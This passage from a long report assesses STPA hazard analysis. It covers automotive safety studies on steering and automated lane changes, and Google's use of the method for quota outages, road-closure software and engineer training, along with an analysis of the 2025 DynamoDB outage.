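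ISO published a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, in June 2022. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These are cases where the engineers specified the wrong behaviour or the system does not perform well enough for its situation.

### Whether carmakers have to use STPA

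Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 requires STPA. Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018) point out in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* that ISO 26262 endorses no particular method of hazard analysis. ISO 21448 puts its guidance on analysing systems in an annex labelled "informative", so a manufacturer can meet the standard without following it. The standard does suggest STPA for finding conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, according to Graubohm and Loba (2024), who tried the method on a driverless vehicle. Ahlbrecht adds in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* that STPA was not developed specifically for this purpose. Engineers therefore have to match its terms to those of the standard and extend the method.

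SAE's J3187, which is devoted to STPA, was issued in February 2022 as *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* for automotive systems. The May 2023 revision, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems*, widened the scope to any industry. That September, SAE added an appendix on human-machine interaction and another on SOTIF. J3187 describes how engineers "may" apply STPA but does not require anyone to use it.

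Germany's car industry association, VDA (2025), lists STPA as one of many methods of risk analysis, but none of its four practical examples of individual methods uses STPA. STPA is still fairly common in work on self-driving cars. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* names it and HAZOP as the two methods developers of autonomous driving most often adopt.

### Three methods on one steering system

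The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, used STPA alongside older methods in a series of studies for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One study, on throttle control in electric vehicles, produced 202 safety requirements (NHTSA, 2020). Becker, Nasser and colleagues earlier studied electric power steering, in which a motor helps the driver steer.

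They analysed a generic design instead of a particular car. It had a feature that varied the motor's help with speed and could push against the driver at high speed to keep the car stable. It could also turn the rear wheels. NHTSA was interested partly because automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, sends its commands through the same steering system. The control structure contained these elements:

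- **Controllers:** the driver and the steering control module
- **Controlled process:** the front and rear wheels
- **Control actions:** the driver turns the steering wheel, and the module commands torque from the assist motor and one of three rear-wheel positions
- **Feedback to the module:** torque on the steering wheel, vehicle speed, the car's rotation and sideways acceleration, and the angle of the rear wheels
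- **Other inputs:** steering requests from systems such as lane centring

For the motor's torque command, the team combined three possible states of the driver's steering with four kinds of request from other systems and three speed ranges, which made 36 contexts. They considered nine ways the command could be given or go wrong in each context, making 324 combinations. An algorithm for simplifying logical conditions then merged the overlapping cases, which left 29 unsafe control actions.

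| Method | Results |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 27 functions and 150 malfunctions, of which 91 could lead to a hazard |
| FMEA | 94 failure modes and 607 potential faults |
| STPA | 5 control actions, 50 unsafe control actions and 798 causal factors |

The team merged the hazards from HAZOP, STPA and an example published by SAE into a list of four. They then derived 125 safety requirements from the FMEA and STPA results. They offered these requirements as an illustration, not as NHTSA policy.

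In one of the 29 unsafe control actions, the module adds torque in the direction the driver is steering when the car is going so fast that the module should reduce the driver's input or leave it alone. The hazard is that the car can move sideways more than the driver intended. One possible cause is an overloaded data connection, which stops new speed readings from reaching the module, so it keeps assisting as if the car were still moving slowly. To address this, two of the requirements state that the system must give less assistance at higher speeds and that the module must check that the speed data it receives are valid and correct. The team rated too much assistance ASIL C instead of D because a driver who had started the turn would probably keep some control of it.

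The merged list of hazards doesn't support the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. Of the four hazards, Becker and colleagues credit drag from badly positioned rear wheels only to HAZOP, and a sudden loss of power assistance only to the SAE example. These gaps may reflect the analysts' choices more than STPA's later steps, since the analysts drew up the first list of hazards from the literature and their own experience.

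Only STPA identified the hazard of the driver's command overriding an active safety system. The team merged it into two of the broader hazards. Under one of the final requirements, designers must define what the steering does when the driver and a safety system send conflicting commands. The FMEA included a fault in the software that chooses between commands, but the commands can also conflict when that software is working.

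Most of the 798 causes look more like FMEA results. Outside disturbances and harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle, such as electrical interference, account for 466 of them. Only 26 concern a wrong or incomplete process model, and three concern conflicting commands. The team set out to study electrical and electronic failures, as ISO 26262 requires, and considered only one fault at a time. Engineers who use STPA within those limits lose much of its advantage.

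The study also assumed a competent driver. The analysts asked whether the driver saw a need to steer, but not how the driver judged this. That limit was reasonable for a study of power steering, but an analysis of a self-driving car has to explain how the car decides when to steer.

### When nobody is ready to take over

SAE's scale of driving automation runs from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself under all conditions. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues split this level in two, depending on whether the driver is paying attention. They cite research showing that people find it hard to stay engaged when they only have to monitor a machine.

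Some safety measures also depend on a driver who is ready to take over. In the power-steering study, the response to a serious fault in the control software was to switch off all assistance and show the driver a red warning light. The driver could still steer through the mechanical connection, with more effort. In a self-steering car, the same response could leave nobody steering. Becker and colleagues also studied steer-by-wire, which sends the driver's commands to the wheels electronically. A version without a mechanical backup has an additional hazard, a complete loss of steering control.

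The 2017 study by Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues examined a fully automated vehicle that Continental, a German supplier of car parts, was developing. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had also run the student experiment at Stuttgart. The team rated every hazardous event C3 because no driver would be expected to take over. For example, they rated a loss of steering on a highway S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. The result would have been ASIL B if a driver could normally control the car.

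Abdulkhaleq and colleagues started with STPA's losses, hazards and control structure, then used HARA to rate the hazards in different driving situations. They fed those situations back into STPA as contexts for unsafe control actions. They considered the methods complementary, because STPA provides no risk ratings and HARA, as ISO 26262 defines it, covers only malfunctions. HARA also helped them fill in the process model, a step for which they had found no guidance in STPA. One variable in the model was road type, with values such as "highway" and "intersection".

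The analysis identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios. That is far more hazards than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommended a year later. Some of the published examples also mix hazards with causes, such as one in which the vehicle "lost steering control because it received wrong ego longitudinal torque".

Some of the resulting constraints are also hard to use. In one scenario, the driving software receives wrong signals because communication with Continental's remote computers breaks down. The team's constraint requires the software to receive correct data from those computers without delay. No designer can guarantee that for a moving car on a radio link. A more useful constraint would state what the car must do when the data are late or missing.

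### A lane change, analysed twice

Continental also had STPA compared with brainstorming by one of its safety experts. Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Missing no Interaction*, studied Cruising Chauffeur, a system under development that would drive on highways and might not return control to the driver for a long time. They limited the analysis to lane changes and looked for hazards that could occur without a malfunction.

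In the team's control structure, Cruising Chauffeur sends a lane-change request to the motion control, which carries it out. The driver can activate the system, and sensors report on the road and other traffic. The team identified 12 hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, and wrote 41 safety requirements. One hazard was that the system does not detect other road users whom the lane change might affect. It could then request a lane change when the next lane has no gap, because its process model wrongly contains one. Inverting this unsafe control action gives the requirement that the system must not request a lane change without a gap. Another requirement was that the system must not lose track of other road users during the manoeuvre. The team noted that it could lose track of them without a fault, if the car's sideways movement disturbed the sensors.

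The expert's analysis contained six requirements that mainly concerned lane changes. The team found a counterpart among the STPA requirements for three of them. They published four of the six:

| Expert's requirement | Counterpart from STPA |
|---|---|
| Change lanes only if the new lane is clear for at least the distance needed to brake to a standstill | Abort the lane change if its preconditions change unexpectedly |
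| Do not block a corridor that traffic has formed for emergency vehicles | Do not request a lane change when traffic or road conditions do not allow it |
| Make no automated lane change while handing control to the driver | None |
| Watch for motorcycles overtaking between the lanes | None |

Even the requirements that correspond to the expert's are vaguer. A programmer who reads "when traffic or road conditions do not allow it" may not think of an emergency corridor. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues warned that developers could satisfy such a requirement with a solution that fails in the special case.

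STPA also led to a requirement the expert had missed. The team had written that road markings must be visible and in good condition, which no carmaker can ensure. While discussing that requirement, they realised that the car should not change lanes if it temporarily cannot detect the marking it would cross, since the line might be solid.

The comparison is small, and the STPA team considered only two traffic situations, while the expert had typically imagined a new one for each requirement. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues concluded that STPA would benefit from starting with a search for traffic situations. They also found that many of the 41 requirements concerned malfunctions or ordinary driving functions, so someone had to sort them. The study is useful evidence because it reports what STPA missed, which few studies by STPA's supporters do.

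### Handing over and sharing control

The missed requirement on handover is the most instructive of the four, because STPA should be good at finding it. During a handover, two controllers exchange authority over the same car, and a command that was safe beforehand may be unsafe. An analyst who had included "handover in progress" among the contexts would probably have found the problem in the third step, but the four types of unsafe control action don't prompt an analyst to consider that context.

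Some systems never hand over control completely. In one kind of lane-keeping assistance, the driver and the software both apply force to the steering wheel, and in some steer-by-wire designs, the software blends the driver's input with its own. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, argue that such systems require analysts to model the driver differently in the control structure, because the driver may be supervising the automation while also sharing the steering with it. If the diagram shows the driver only as a supervisor, analysts could overlook what happens when the driver and the software try to steer in different directions. The paper offers a new model of vehicle control and a method "inspired" by STPA. Monkhouse had developed the subject in a doctoral thesis at York, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard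 Causes* (2022).

Cruising Chauffeur was required to warn the driver and hand over control if the car lost contact with the remote computers. A robotaxi has no driver, so it would have to stop safely by itself or get help from remote staff. A remote worker is another controller in the diagram and needs feedback about the car. That feedback may arrive late or show only part of the scene, and the car may need help because the connection has failed. Analysts would also have to include the operating company, which decides how many cars each remote worker looks after and when a car may wait for an answer.

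### Machine perception and the open road

In a self-driving car, the software's process model depends on perception, which developers usually build with machine learning. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems* (Zimmermann, 2022) applied STPA to openpilot, driving software from the start-up Comma AI, because it has safety-critical AI components and publicly available code.

An analyst can treat such a component as a source of feedback and ask what happens if it misses a motorcycle. The car might move into the motorcycle's path, so the analyst would require a second type of sensor or a more cautious manoeuvre. But unlike the A320's braking software, the network has no rules an analyst can read to find out which motorcycles it will miss, so developers have to look for those cases by testing.

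ISO 21448 calls for a search for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. Low sun might be one for a camera. But nobody can list all the circumstances a car will meet. For the risk ratings in the power-steering study, the analysts described driving with seven variables, including speed, visibility and the presence of pedestrians. The values they listed allow 1,800 combinations, many of them absurd, such as driving at very high speed in a car park, and they chose 26. None of the variables would have captured an emergency corridor or a motorcycle between lanes, but in that study a human driver was there to handle such situations.

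More detail also makes the analysis more complex. The University of York reports that an analysis of automated lane centring, which is only one part of driving, identified more than 1,000 causal factors, and takes this as a sign of how complex the approach is. Graubohm and Loba likewise proposed additions to STPA after trying it on a driverless vehicle. STPA can organise the search for dangerous situations and connect each one to a decision by the car or its operators, but developers still need road data, simulation and people with imagination to supply the situations.

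The Volpe and Continental studies ended with requirements, so they cannot show that STPA reduced harm on the road. Volpe analysed a generic design, and Continental's systems were still in development. Few crashes at a robotaxi company that used STPA would not show it either, because testing, choice of roads and software quality also affect the number of crashes. Better evidence would be a case where STPA identified a hazard before launch, a design change removed it, and vehicles without the change later had the same kind of crash.

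## Google's first analyses and the quota outage, from 2020

A company that runs its own software can collect that kind of evidence faster than a carmaker can, because it changes its systems constantly, sees the outages itself and has full records of what led to them. Google began to try STPA in about 2020, on systems made up of software and the people who run it. Its site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep its services running, already had a well-developed way of managing failure, but some losses did not fit it, which is partly why they turned to STPA.

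### Error budgets

SREs set a numerical target for each service, called a service level objective. For example, 99.9% of requests might have to succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*, the amount of failure the team allows. A service with a billion requests in that time could fail a million of them or be down completely for about 43 minutes.

Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google, explains the purpose of an error budget in the company's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Reliability and innovation conflict, because the surest way to keep a working service reliable is to stop changing it. The budget lets developers release new versions as fast as they like until failures have used it up, and then they have to stop.

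If one service relies on another, engineers also check that the second one's target is strict enough to support the first. Alerts warn them when a service is using up its budget too fast. After an outage, they write a *postmortem*, a review of what happened and what to repair. Google asks them to look for changes that would prevent a whole class of outages.

In Google's December 2024 article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss write that error budgets worked well for web services that mostly stored no data. A user can repeat a failed search a second later, but nobody can make a leaked message private again or recover a deleted photograph that has no copy. They say the error budget is zero for privacy breaches, data loss and violations of regulations.

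With a budget of zero, developers have no allowance to use up, so they can't use the budget to judge when to slow down, and the first sign of trouble is the loss itself. Zero is also only a goal, and STPA can't guarantee it either.

Falzone and Sloss point out a related limit of postmortems, which is that learning from past failures takes a lot of data, and Google works hard to prevent the failures that would supply it. They also criticise the usual practice of explaining a failure as a chain of events, such as a bug that combined with weak rate limits to take thousands of servers offline. Someone writing a postmortem could start that chain when the servers went down, when someone changed the limits, when someone wrote the bug, or when engineers first automated the maintenance work. The choice is subjective, and it affects what gets fixed.

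### The pilot

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives the main result of Google's pilot, citing a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers working part time for five months found defects, and an analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part time meant half their hours, the pilot took about five person-months, which is little work for preventing four major incidents at a company of Google's size.

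The figure relies, though, on a judgement that fixing a particular defect would have prevented a particular incident, which is easier to believe after the incident has shown why the defect matters. The two people who reported the result were also an STPA facilitator at Google and one of the method's developers. They did not give the total number of incidents, and preventing four out of fifty would be useful but much less remarkable than preventing four out of five.

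Mylius quotes the figure a second time as "4 other major incidents". If that is the original wording, the engineers may have started with an incident they already knew about and then found that the same analysis covered four more.

Google kept using the method after the pilot. By October 2025, one of the engineers who taught Klein and colleagues' workshop had spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of the company's internal systems.

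### The quota outage

Falzone and Sloss explain STPA through an outage that they date to 2021. Google gives many of its internal services a *quota*, a limit on the computing resources each one may use. To avoid waste, a program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and lowers the quota if the service consistently uses less than it is allowed.

In STPA's terms, the rightsizer is a controller and the quota system is its controlled process. The control action is to reduce a service's quota. The feedback is the service's current usage, which several data collectors gather and other code combines into one figure.

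The unsafe control action is the rightsizer reducing a service's quota below what the service needs. It is the type in which a controller gives a command it should not give. Inverting it gives the constraint that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs.

Falzone and Sloss then look for causes in four places, which match Thomas's four classes of scenario. The low usage figure caused the outage, and the other examples below are illustrations.

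| Where to look | How a service could lose quota that it needs |
|---|---|
| The rightsizer's decision | The usage figures are correct, but the rightsizer bases the cut on an unusually quiet week |
| Feedback to the rightsizer | The usage figure is too low |
| The path to the quota system | The rightsizer withdraws a mistaken cut, but the withdrawal never arrives |
| The quota system's response | The quota system receives a small cut and applies a large one |

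The outage itself developed over several weeks:

1. The rightsizer received a usage figure that was too low for a critical service in Google's infrastructure.
2. It followed its rule and calculated a new quota far below what the service was really using.
3. The cut did not take effect immediately. As a precaution, the system held it for several weeks so that someone could intervene if it was wrong.
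4. Nobody received any notice of the pending cut.
5. The cut took effect, and a significant outage followed.

During the wait, the service still had its old quota, so it had enough resources and an alert based on its error budget would not have fired. But the system was already in a hazardous state, and the engineers had weeks to correct it.

In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Garrett Holthaus, a technical writer at the company, describes what appears to be the same outage without naming the programs. Holthaus gives the wait as 30 days and distinguishes two faults in the feedback: one program gave another a wrong figure, and the software gave its engineers no effective warning. The two accounts differ slightly on the missing warning. Falzone and Sloss write that the system never sent anyone feedback about the change, while Holthaus writes that indicators of it existed but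 no engineer was monitoring them. If the indicators already existed, the fix may only require adding an alarm rather than building new feedback.

The missing warning belongs to a second control loop, in which the engineers are the controller and can cancel a pending quota cut. The unsafe control action in this loop is failing to cancel a cut that would leave a service without enough quota. The matching constraint is that the people responsible for a service must learn of a harmful cut in time to stop it. The delay before the cut gave the engineers time to cancel it, but they got no warning that they needed to.

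Even a perfect algorithm would have made the same cut and violated the rightsizer's constraint, because the usage figure was its only information about what a service required. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to the algorithm that adjusted the quotas and understood the feedback less well. Falzone and Sloss report that the improvements involved other parts of the system, some of which had seemed unrelated, but do not list the improvements. Plausible ones would be an independent measurement of usage or a limit on the size of a single cut.

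Falzone and Sloss use STPA to explain an outage that had already happened, but they present the analysis first, so readers could easily mistake it for a successful prediction. They acknowledge that Google missed its chance to prevent the outage. Other methods could have led to the same scenario. An analyst doing an FMEA, for example, could list "usage figure too low" as a fault and trace it to the cut. STPA's advantage here is that it makes analysts examine feedback as routinely as commands. Holthaus reports that most software developers spend less time, if any, on designing feedback than on designing commands.

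### A similar outage in December 2020

Google had an outage with the same mechanism on 14 December 2020. It lasted 47 minutes, according to IT World Canada, and began with the User ID Service, which keeps a unique identifier for every account and handles login credentials. In October, engineers had registered this service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place. Those parts reported the service's usage as zero.

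A grace period delayed the effect. When it expired, automated quota systems cut the service's quota, and Google could no longer verify users' requests. SecurityWeek quotes Google as explaining that its safety checks against unintended quota changes did not cover the case where the reported load for a single service was zero.

This may be the outage that Falzone and Sloss describe, with the year slightly wrong. No published account connects the two. At least six weeks passed between the October change and the December cut, longer than the 30 days Holthaus reports, but the grace period may not have started immediately.

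If there were two outages, Google suffered almost the same one twice within about a year, despite publishing a detailed explanation of the first. That would support Falzone and Sloss's complaint that fixing the causes of one incident can let the problem return elsewhere. Anyone who analysed the rightsizer after December 2020 could also have already read about a false usage figure and a delayed cut. If there was only one outage, the analysts already knew the full explanation. Either way, the example shows how STPA organises an explanation but gives little evidence of whether it would have produced the scenario unprompted.

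### What Google claims and what it has published

By December 2024 Falzone and Sloss were making much broader claims. They said Google had analysed some of its most complex systems, each in engineer-weeks, and had found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. Engineers had dealt with these before they caused outages, with both quick fixes and longer projects that went through normal planning. Falzone and Sloss add that Google had used STPA to anticipate problems just like the quota outage in many systems. Work was continuing on Google Cloud, the company's internal networks and several products.

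Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that his team has "prevented major incidents", though the abstract gives no number. This is a stronger claim than finding scenarios, because some scenarios would never have occurred, other safeguards would have caught some of those that did, and a few might have caused only a minor fault.

Google has not published the figures that would settle how much the method helps. Google's own page on the subject collects talks, articles and a podcast, but it does not report:

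- how often the analysed systems had outages before and after the analysis, compared with similar systems that nobody analysed
- how many scenarios turned out to be impossible or too trivial to repair
- how many later outages in the analysed systems had causes that the analysis had missed

Google has good reason to keep the scenarios private, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. Totals would reveal much less, but they would still need careful reading, because a team is likely to ask for an analysis after a bad year, and the next year would probably be better even without one.

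A large outage in June 2025 shows why the misses matter. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which reposts Google's initial statement, an automated process sent an invalid quota update to the system that manages requests to Google's services. The update spread worldwide, and the system began rejecting external requests. Most regions recovered within two hours, but recovery took much longer in one region, where a database became overloaded.

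As in the earlier outages, an automatic change to a quota cut off something that was working. This happened six months after Falzone and Sloss named Google Cloud as a focus of their STPA work. But Google has not said whether anyone had analysed that system, so the outage can't count as a failure of STPA. If someone had, it would matter whether they missed the scenario or found it and were waiting for a repair.

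The comprehensive list that Klein and colleagues promise from STPA also doesn't match Google's practice. In Google's podcast, Klein says that his colleagues usually do about 20% of an STPA and rarely have time to finish, mainly because they find so much to fix in that first part. Snover adds that the approach taught at MIT suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem, and that commercial software needs a lighter version.

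Stopping the analysis at 20% is a sensible use of limited time and may well produce most of the benefit, but it weakens the original argument for adopting STPA. Google's engineers wanted something better than error budgets for losses that must never happen, and a partial analysis leaves most of the possible causes of those losses unexamined. Klein says the engineers then choose repairs partly by cost, perhaps removing 80% of the problems for 20% of the money. That is reasonable for a slow web page, but for a privacy breach the team would need some reason to think the remaining problems were unlikely or minor, and STPA doesn't estimate likelihood or severity.

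### The DynamoDB outage and the problem of hindsight

A later outage at Amazon let an outsider try STPA on a public case. The outage affected DynamoDB, a database service that many companies' software depends on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the first period of errors in the Northern Virginia region from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 to 2:40 a.m. the next day, Pacific time. Related problems continued until that afternoon.

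The trouble started in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into network addresses. One program, the Planner, checks the machines that distribute incoming requests and writes plans for directing traffic to them. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans and delete very old ones. The copies work independently, so the others can continue if one fails.

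On the night of the outage, one Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the active one but was then held up by long delays. During those delays, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then replaced that plan with its own older one, relying on its outdated check. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the older plan because of its age, even though it was now active. This left the DNS record for DynamoDB in the region empty, and no Enactor could apply another plan to restore it.

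Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* examines whether STPA would have found the problem before the outage. Its author, a self-described amateur outsider, drew a control structure from AWS's summary and listed four control actions: issuing, adding, activating and deleting a plan. The main hazard was a bad active plan, such as one that sent traffic to unhealthy machines. The author estimates that the analysis would take about two hours, not counting the writing, and concludes that it uncovered every contributing cause. It also produced six possible causes of future outages, such as trouble starting the system when it has no DNS records.

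One unsafe control action is an Enactor deleting a plan while that plan is active. An analyst could identify this by asking when the delete command would be dangerous, without knowing about the outage or foreseeing the slow Enactor. A constraint that no Enactor may delete the active plan would have prevented the empty record, provided that the software checked and deleted in a single step, so that nothing could change in between. This is the best argument for STPA in the analysis, and it depends little on hindsight.

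Other parts of the analysis depend more on hindsight. The author tried to limit this by using the timeline only to work out how the system was built, but the timeline also revealed what was wrong with it. The control structure shows no feedback to an Enactor about which plan is active when it deletes one, because the outage suggested that no such check existed. An Amazon engineer drawing the same diagram a month earlier might have assumed that the check existed and included an arrow for it.

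The author also skipped branches that led away from the outage, arguing that this saved time without changing what the method could find. When a scenario pointed to some other fault, the author often assumed that Amazon's engineers had dealt with it. But on asking why an Enactor might be unable to activate a plan when none was active, the author recognised the answer from the timeline. The author supposed that Amazon's engineers would have worked out the details if they had asked the same question. A real team would have had to decide how much time to give each question without knowing which one mattered.

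Entropic Thoughts rightly notes that almost any fault looks obvious once someone has explained it, and that the hard part for engineers is directing attention to it in time. An analyst who finds the fault after reading the explanation also has the benefit of hindsight. The analysis was not fully independent of STPA's supporters, as Thomas and Ruben Barroso, one of Google's STPA instructors, reviewed a draft.

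Amazon's engineers could also have known about STPA. *Failing over without Falling over*, which Cockcroft wrote while working at AWS, shows how to use it to analyze the hazards of switching to a backup system. It is not publicly known whether the DynamoDB team ever tried STPA.

Hindsight is easier to rule out when analysts record their scenarios before anything goes wrong. Fletcher did this for the Rolls-Royce engine control in a 2014 talk, two years before the first double shutdown. Google could test its existing software analyses in a similar way, by asking engineers who took no part in them to compare each dated list of scenarios with the outages that followed. Analysts can also start before a system exists, when there are no outages to explain, as Google's did with software for showing road closures on its maps.

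## Google applies STPA before code is written, and tries to teach it, from 2021

Google designed its road-closure software to keep Google Maps up to date with an outside supplier's lists of closed roads. The design looked simple. The software would read the newest list, work out what had changed, and write the changes to a database. Reviewers had approved the design, but nobody had written the code, when Theo Klein, a site reliability engineer on Google Maps, asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA on it.

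### Three lists of closed roads

Klein and colleagues started from one hazard, that Google Maps doesn't match the supplier's data on road closures. Google could lose its users' trust and get bad publicity as a result. In Google's podcast, Klein imagines Google Maps sending drivers across the route of a New York parade that the city announced months earlier.

The main controller in the design was a program called the Snapshot Differ. It compared each new list with the previous one and sent commands to a second program, which added closures to the map or removed them. The engineering team received status reports from both programs and could change how the programs worked.

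The unsafe control action was that the Snapshot Differ does not order a closure when a road on the supplier's list is missing from the map. Klein and colleagues use three successive lists to show how a program that follows its rule correctly could do this:

| List | Roads on the supplier's list | Order from the Snapshot Differ | Closures on the map afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-95, 14th Street | None (starting point) | I-95, 14th Street |
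| 2 | I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | Add 25th Street, but the update fails | I-95, 14th Street |
| 3 | 14th Street, 25th Street | Remove I-95 | 14th Street |

The update for 25th Street might fail because a request gets lost on the network or because every permitted retry fails. When list 3 arrives, 25th Street is on both that list and the previous one, so the Snapshot Differ finds no change there. It removes I-95, which has reopened, but never retries the update for 25th Street.

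In the program's process model, the previous list matched the map. That is true only while every update succeeds, and the program received no feedback from the map that could correct the model. The same flaw could also cause the opposite error. If the order to remove the I-95 closure had failed, the map would have kept showing an open highway as closed.

Klein and colleagues say that no component failed. That is slightly overstated, since an update did fail, but network requests often fail and designers have to allow for it. An engineer doing an FMEA could also have listed "update lost", but would have found the flaw only by following the effects as far as list 3 instead of assuming that the next list would correct the error.

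In the redesign, the Snapshot Differ receives the closures that are actually on the map as feedback. Given list 3, it would order the I-95 closure removed, because it is on the map but not on the list, and the 25th Street closure added, because it is on the list but not on the map. It therefore retries a failed update with every new list. Many programmers know this pattern. One of the podcast's hosts compares it to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software, in which programs keep comparing the intended state with the observed state. The people who approved the design missed the flaw, though a reviewer who had this pattern in mind might have caught it without STPA.

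### What the analysis cost and saved

The first session revealed about three gaps, and the developers asked for another. Klein says in the podcast that five engineers found seven design flaws in a combined total of about 27 hours, including the time to fix them, which only meant rewriting the design document. Klein and colleagues give a total of 26 engineer-hours, or less than four hours per flaw.

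They compare this with the months of work the flaws would have required if found later. In March 2025, Klein had described the saving as "months of costly rework". Thomas and colleagues put the saving at weeks or months, and say the analysis also prevented a major outage for all users in a region.

The flaw is easy to confirm, because anyone can work through the three lists on paper. The analysts found it before the software existed, so hindsight can't explain the result, which makes this better evidence than Google's account of the quota outage. The saving is harder to confirm, because it is an estimate by the people who ran the analysis, and nobody built the original design to see what would have happened. A tester who blocked one update and then sent another list would have exposed the flaw before launch. But the estimate could be far too high and the analysis would still have saved more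 time than it took, since one month of one engineer's time is about 160 hours, six times the hours spent on the analysis.

The case doesn't show how STPA compares with other ways of using 26 hours for a second review. Google also chose which case to present and has explained only one of the seven flaws in detail.

### A shorter version of the method

Google usually stops its analyses early, and the road-closure team examined only about a fifth of its control structure. Holthaus says that a typical control structure diagram has 10 to 15 boxes, while Holthaus's example of a data flow diagram has 33 and is still simple by Google's standards. Holthaus also shows a control structure diagram from a real analysis with only four boxes. As soon as the analysts had drawn it, they saw that one controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions.

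The *STPA Handbook* also recommends abstract diagrams, so Google differs from it mainly by stopping sooner. Even the first two steps expose problems. Snover says analysts often find broken feedback. The next most common problem is that nobody answers when they ask what the system is for.

Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, describe an even lighter use, on a programme that selects training material about generative AI for Google's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 person-hours. Ram and Holthaus describe the result as accurate but not exhaustive. Some of Google's divisions were taking part more than others, and the control structure suggested that the problem lay in the loop between the programme and senior leaders, who supplied staff and support and received status reports. The team decided to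 improve the reports to win stronger support. Ram and Holthaus report faster onboarding and more help from executives, but give no measurements.

Google also ranks fixes differently. Klein and colleagues plot each proposed fix on a chart of effort against impact, which has four regions:

- **Quick wins:** low effort, high impact
- **Big projects:** high effort, high impact
- **Fill-in jobs:** low effort, low impact
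- **Thankless tasks:** high effort, low impact

Leveson's scale, by comparison, ranks by severity and by how well a design can control the cause, and leaves out the effort a fix takes. Google's engineers have good reasons to include it. Several small fixes this week may remove more risk than one large fix next year, and a team can repair an online service on any day, unlike an aircraft. Engineers can also usually estimate how much work a fix will take.

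If a severe hazard is expensive to fix, the fix can end up among the big projects, where it competes with new features for people and money. A team can finish every item on a long list of quick wins and still leave the worst hazard in place.

Google's own record suggests that this risk is real. Thomas and colleagues report that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. As they say, this proves that the method finds real problems, but it also means that the outages happened even though the flaws had been identified. They don't explain why. A few weeks may have been too short for any repair, or easier repairs may have been done first.

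A team can reduce the risk with a safeguard that takes little effort while it postpones the big project. For the road closures, that might be a daily count of roads that are on the list but not on the map, with an alert if the count isn't zero. Google could also exclude from the chart any hazard that could lead to a privacy breach or another loss with an error budget of zero. Engineers would then have to fix such a hazard, and effort would affect only how they fix it.

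### Teaching software engineers

Google needed more people who could run these analyses, and training them was hard. The first class, in 2021, had 40 people. Instructors then taught from existing material, which drew its examples from physical systems such as the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. According to Holthaus, engineers found the stories interesting but didn't see how they applied to software-only systems. The instructors began adding examples from Google.

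They also tried teaching only the control structure in a two-day workshop. The seven participants brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful comments. Choosing the right level of abstraction was hard to teach in two days. The diagrams were also less convincing without the later steps, which use them to find flaws.

So Google moved to teaching all four steps, at first in one-hour courses and then in a three-day workshop. Registration filled within a few days, but only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus attributes this to the difficulty of finding three free days. Google responded with 30- and 60-minute tutorials, hoping that the most motivated people would go on to the workshop.

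The people who did attend enjoyed the course, but most never tried STPA on their own systems. Google had wanted them only to start an analysis, so that an expert could join later and get results quickly. The next version of the course used short recordings, homework and templates so that participants would start analysing their own systems as they learned. Google has not published figures on whether this worked.

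One likely reason for the low uptake is that the benefit is hard to see. Engineers can easily show that they repaired a service after an outage, but not that they prevented one by removing a flaw from a design document. The training may still have changed how people design software. Holthaus reports that examples of missing feedback made the strongest impression, and that engineers began to ask what would happen if a neighbouring system sent them wrong or late information. Engineers who habitually ask that question may notice without a full analysis that a program never checks the map.

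By 2026 Google's instructors were also teaching engineers from other companies. Klein and colleagues had warned in October 2025 that nobody would learn the method in 90 minutes. On 23 March 2026 Klein and Holthaus taught the rollback exercise with Thomas at MIT. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) announced a session of almost four hours in Seattle the following afternoon, in which small groups would work on a real Google system. The third chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in October, covers safety engineering for software. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

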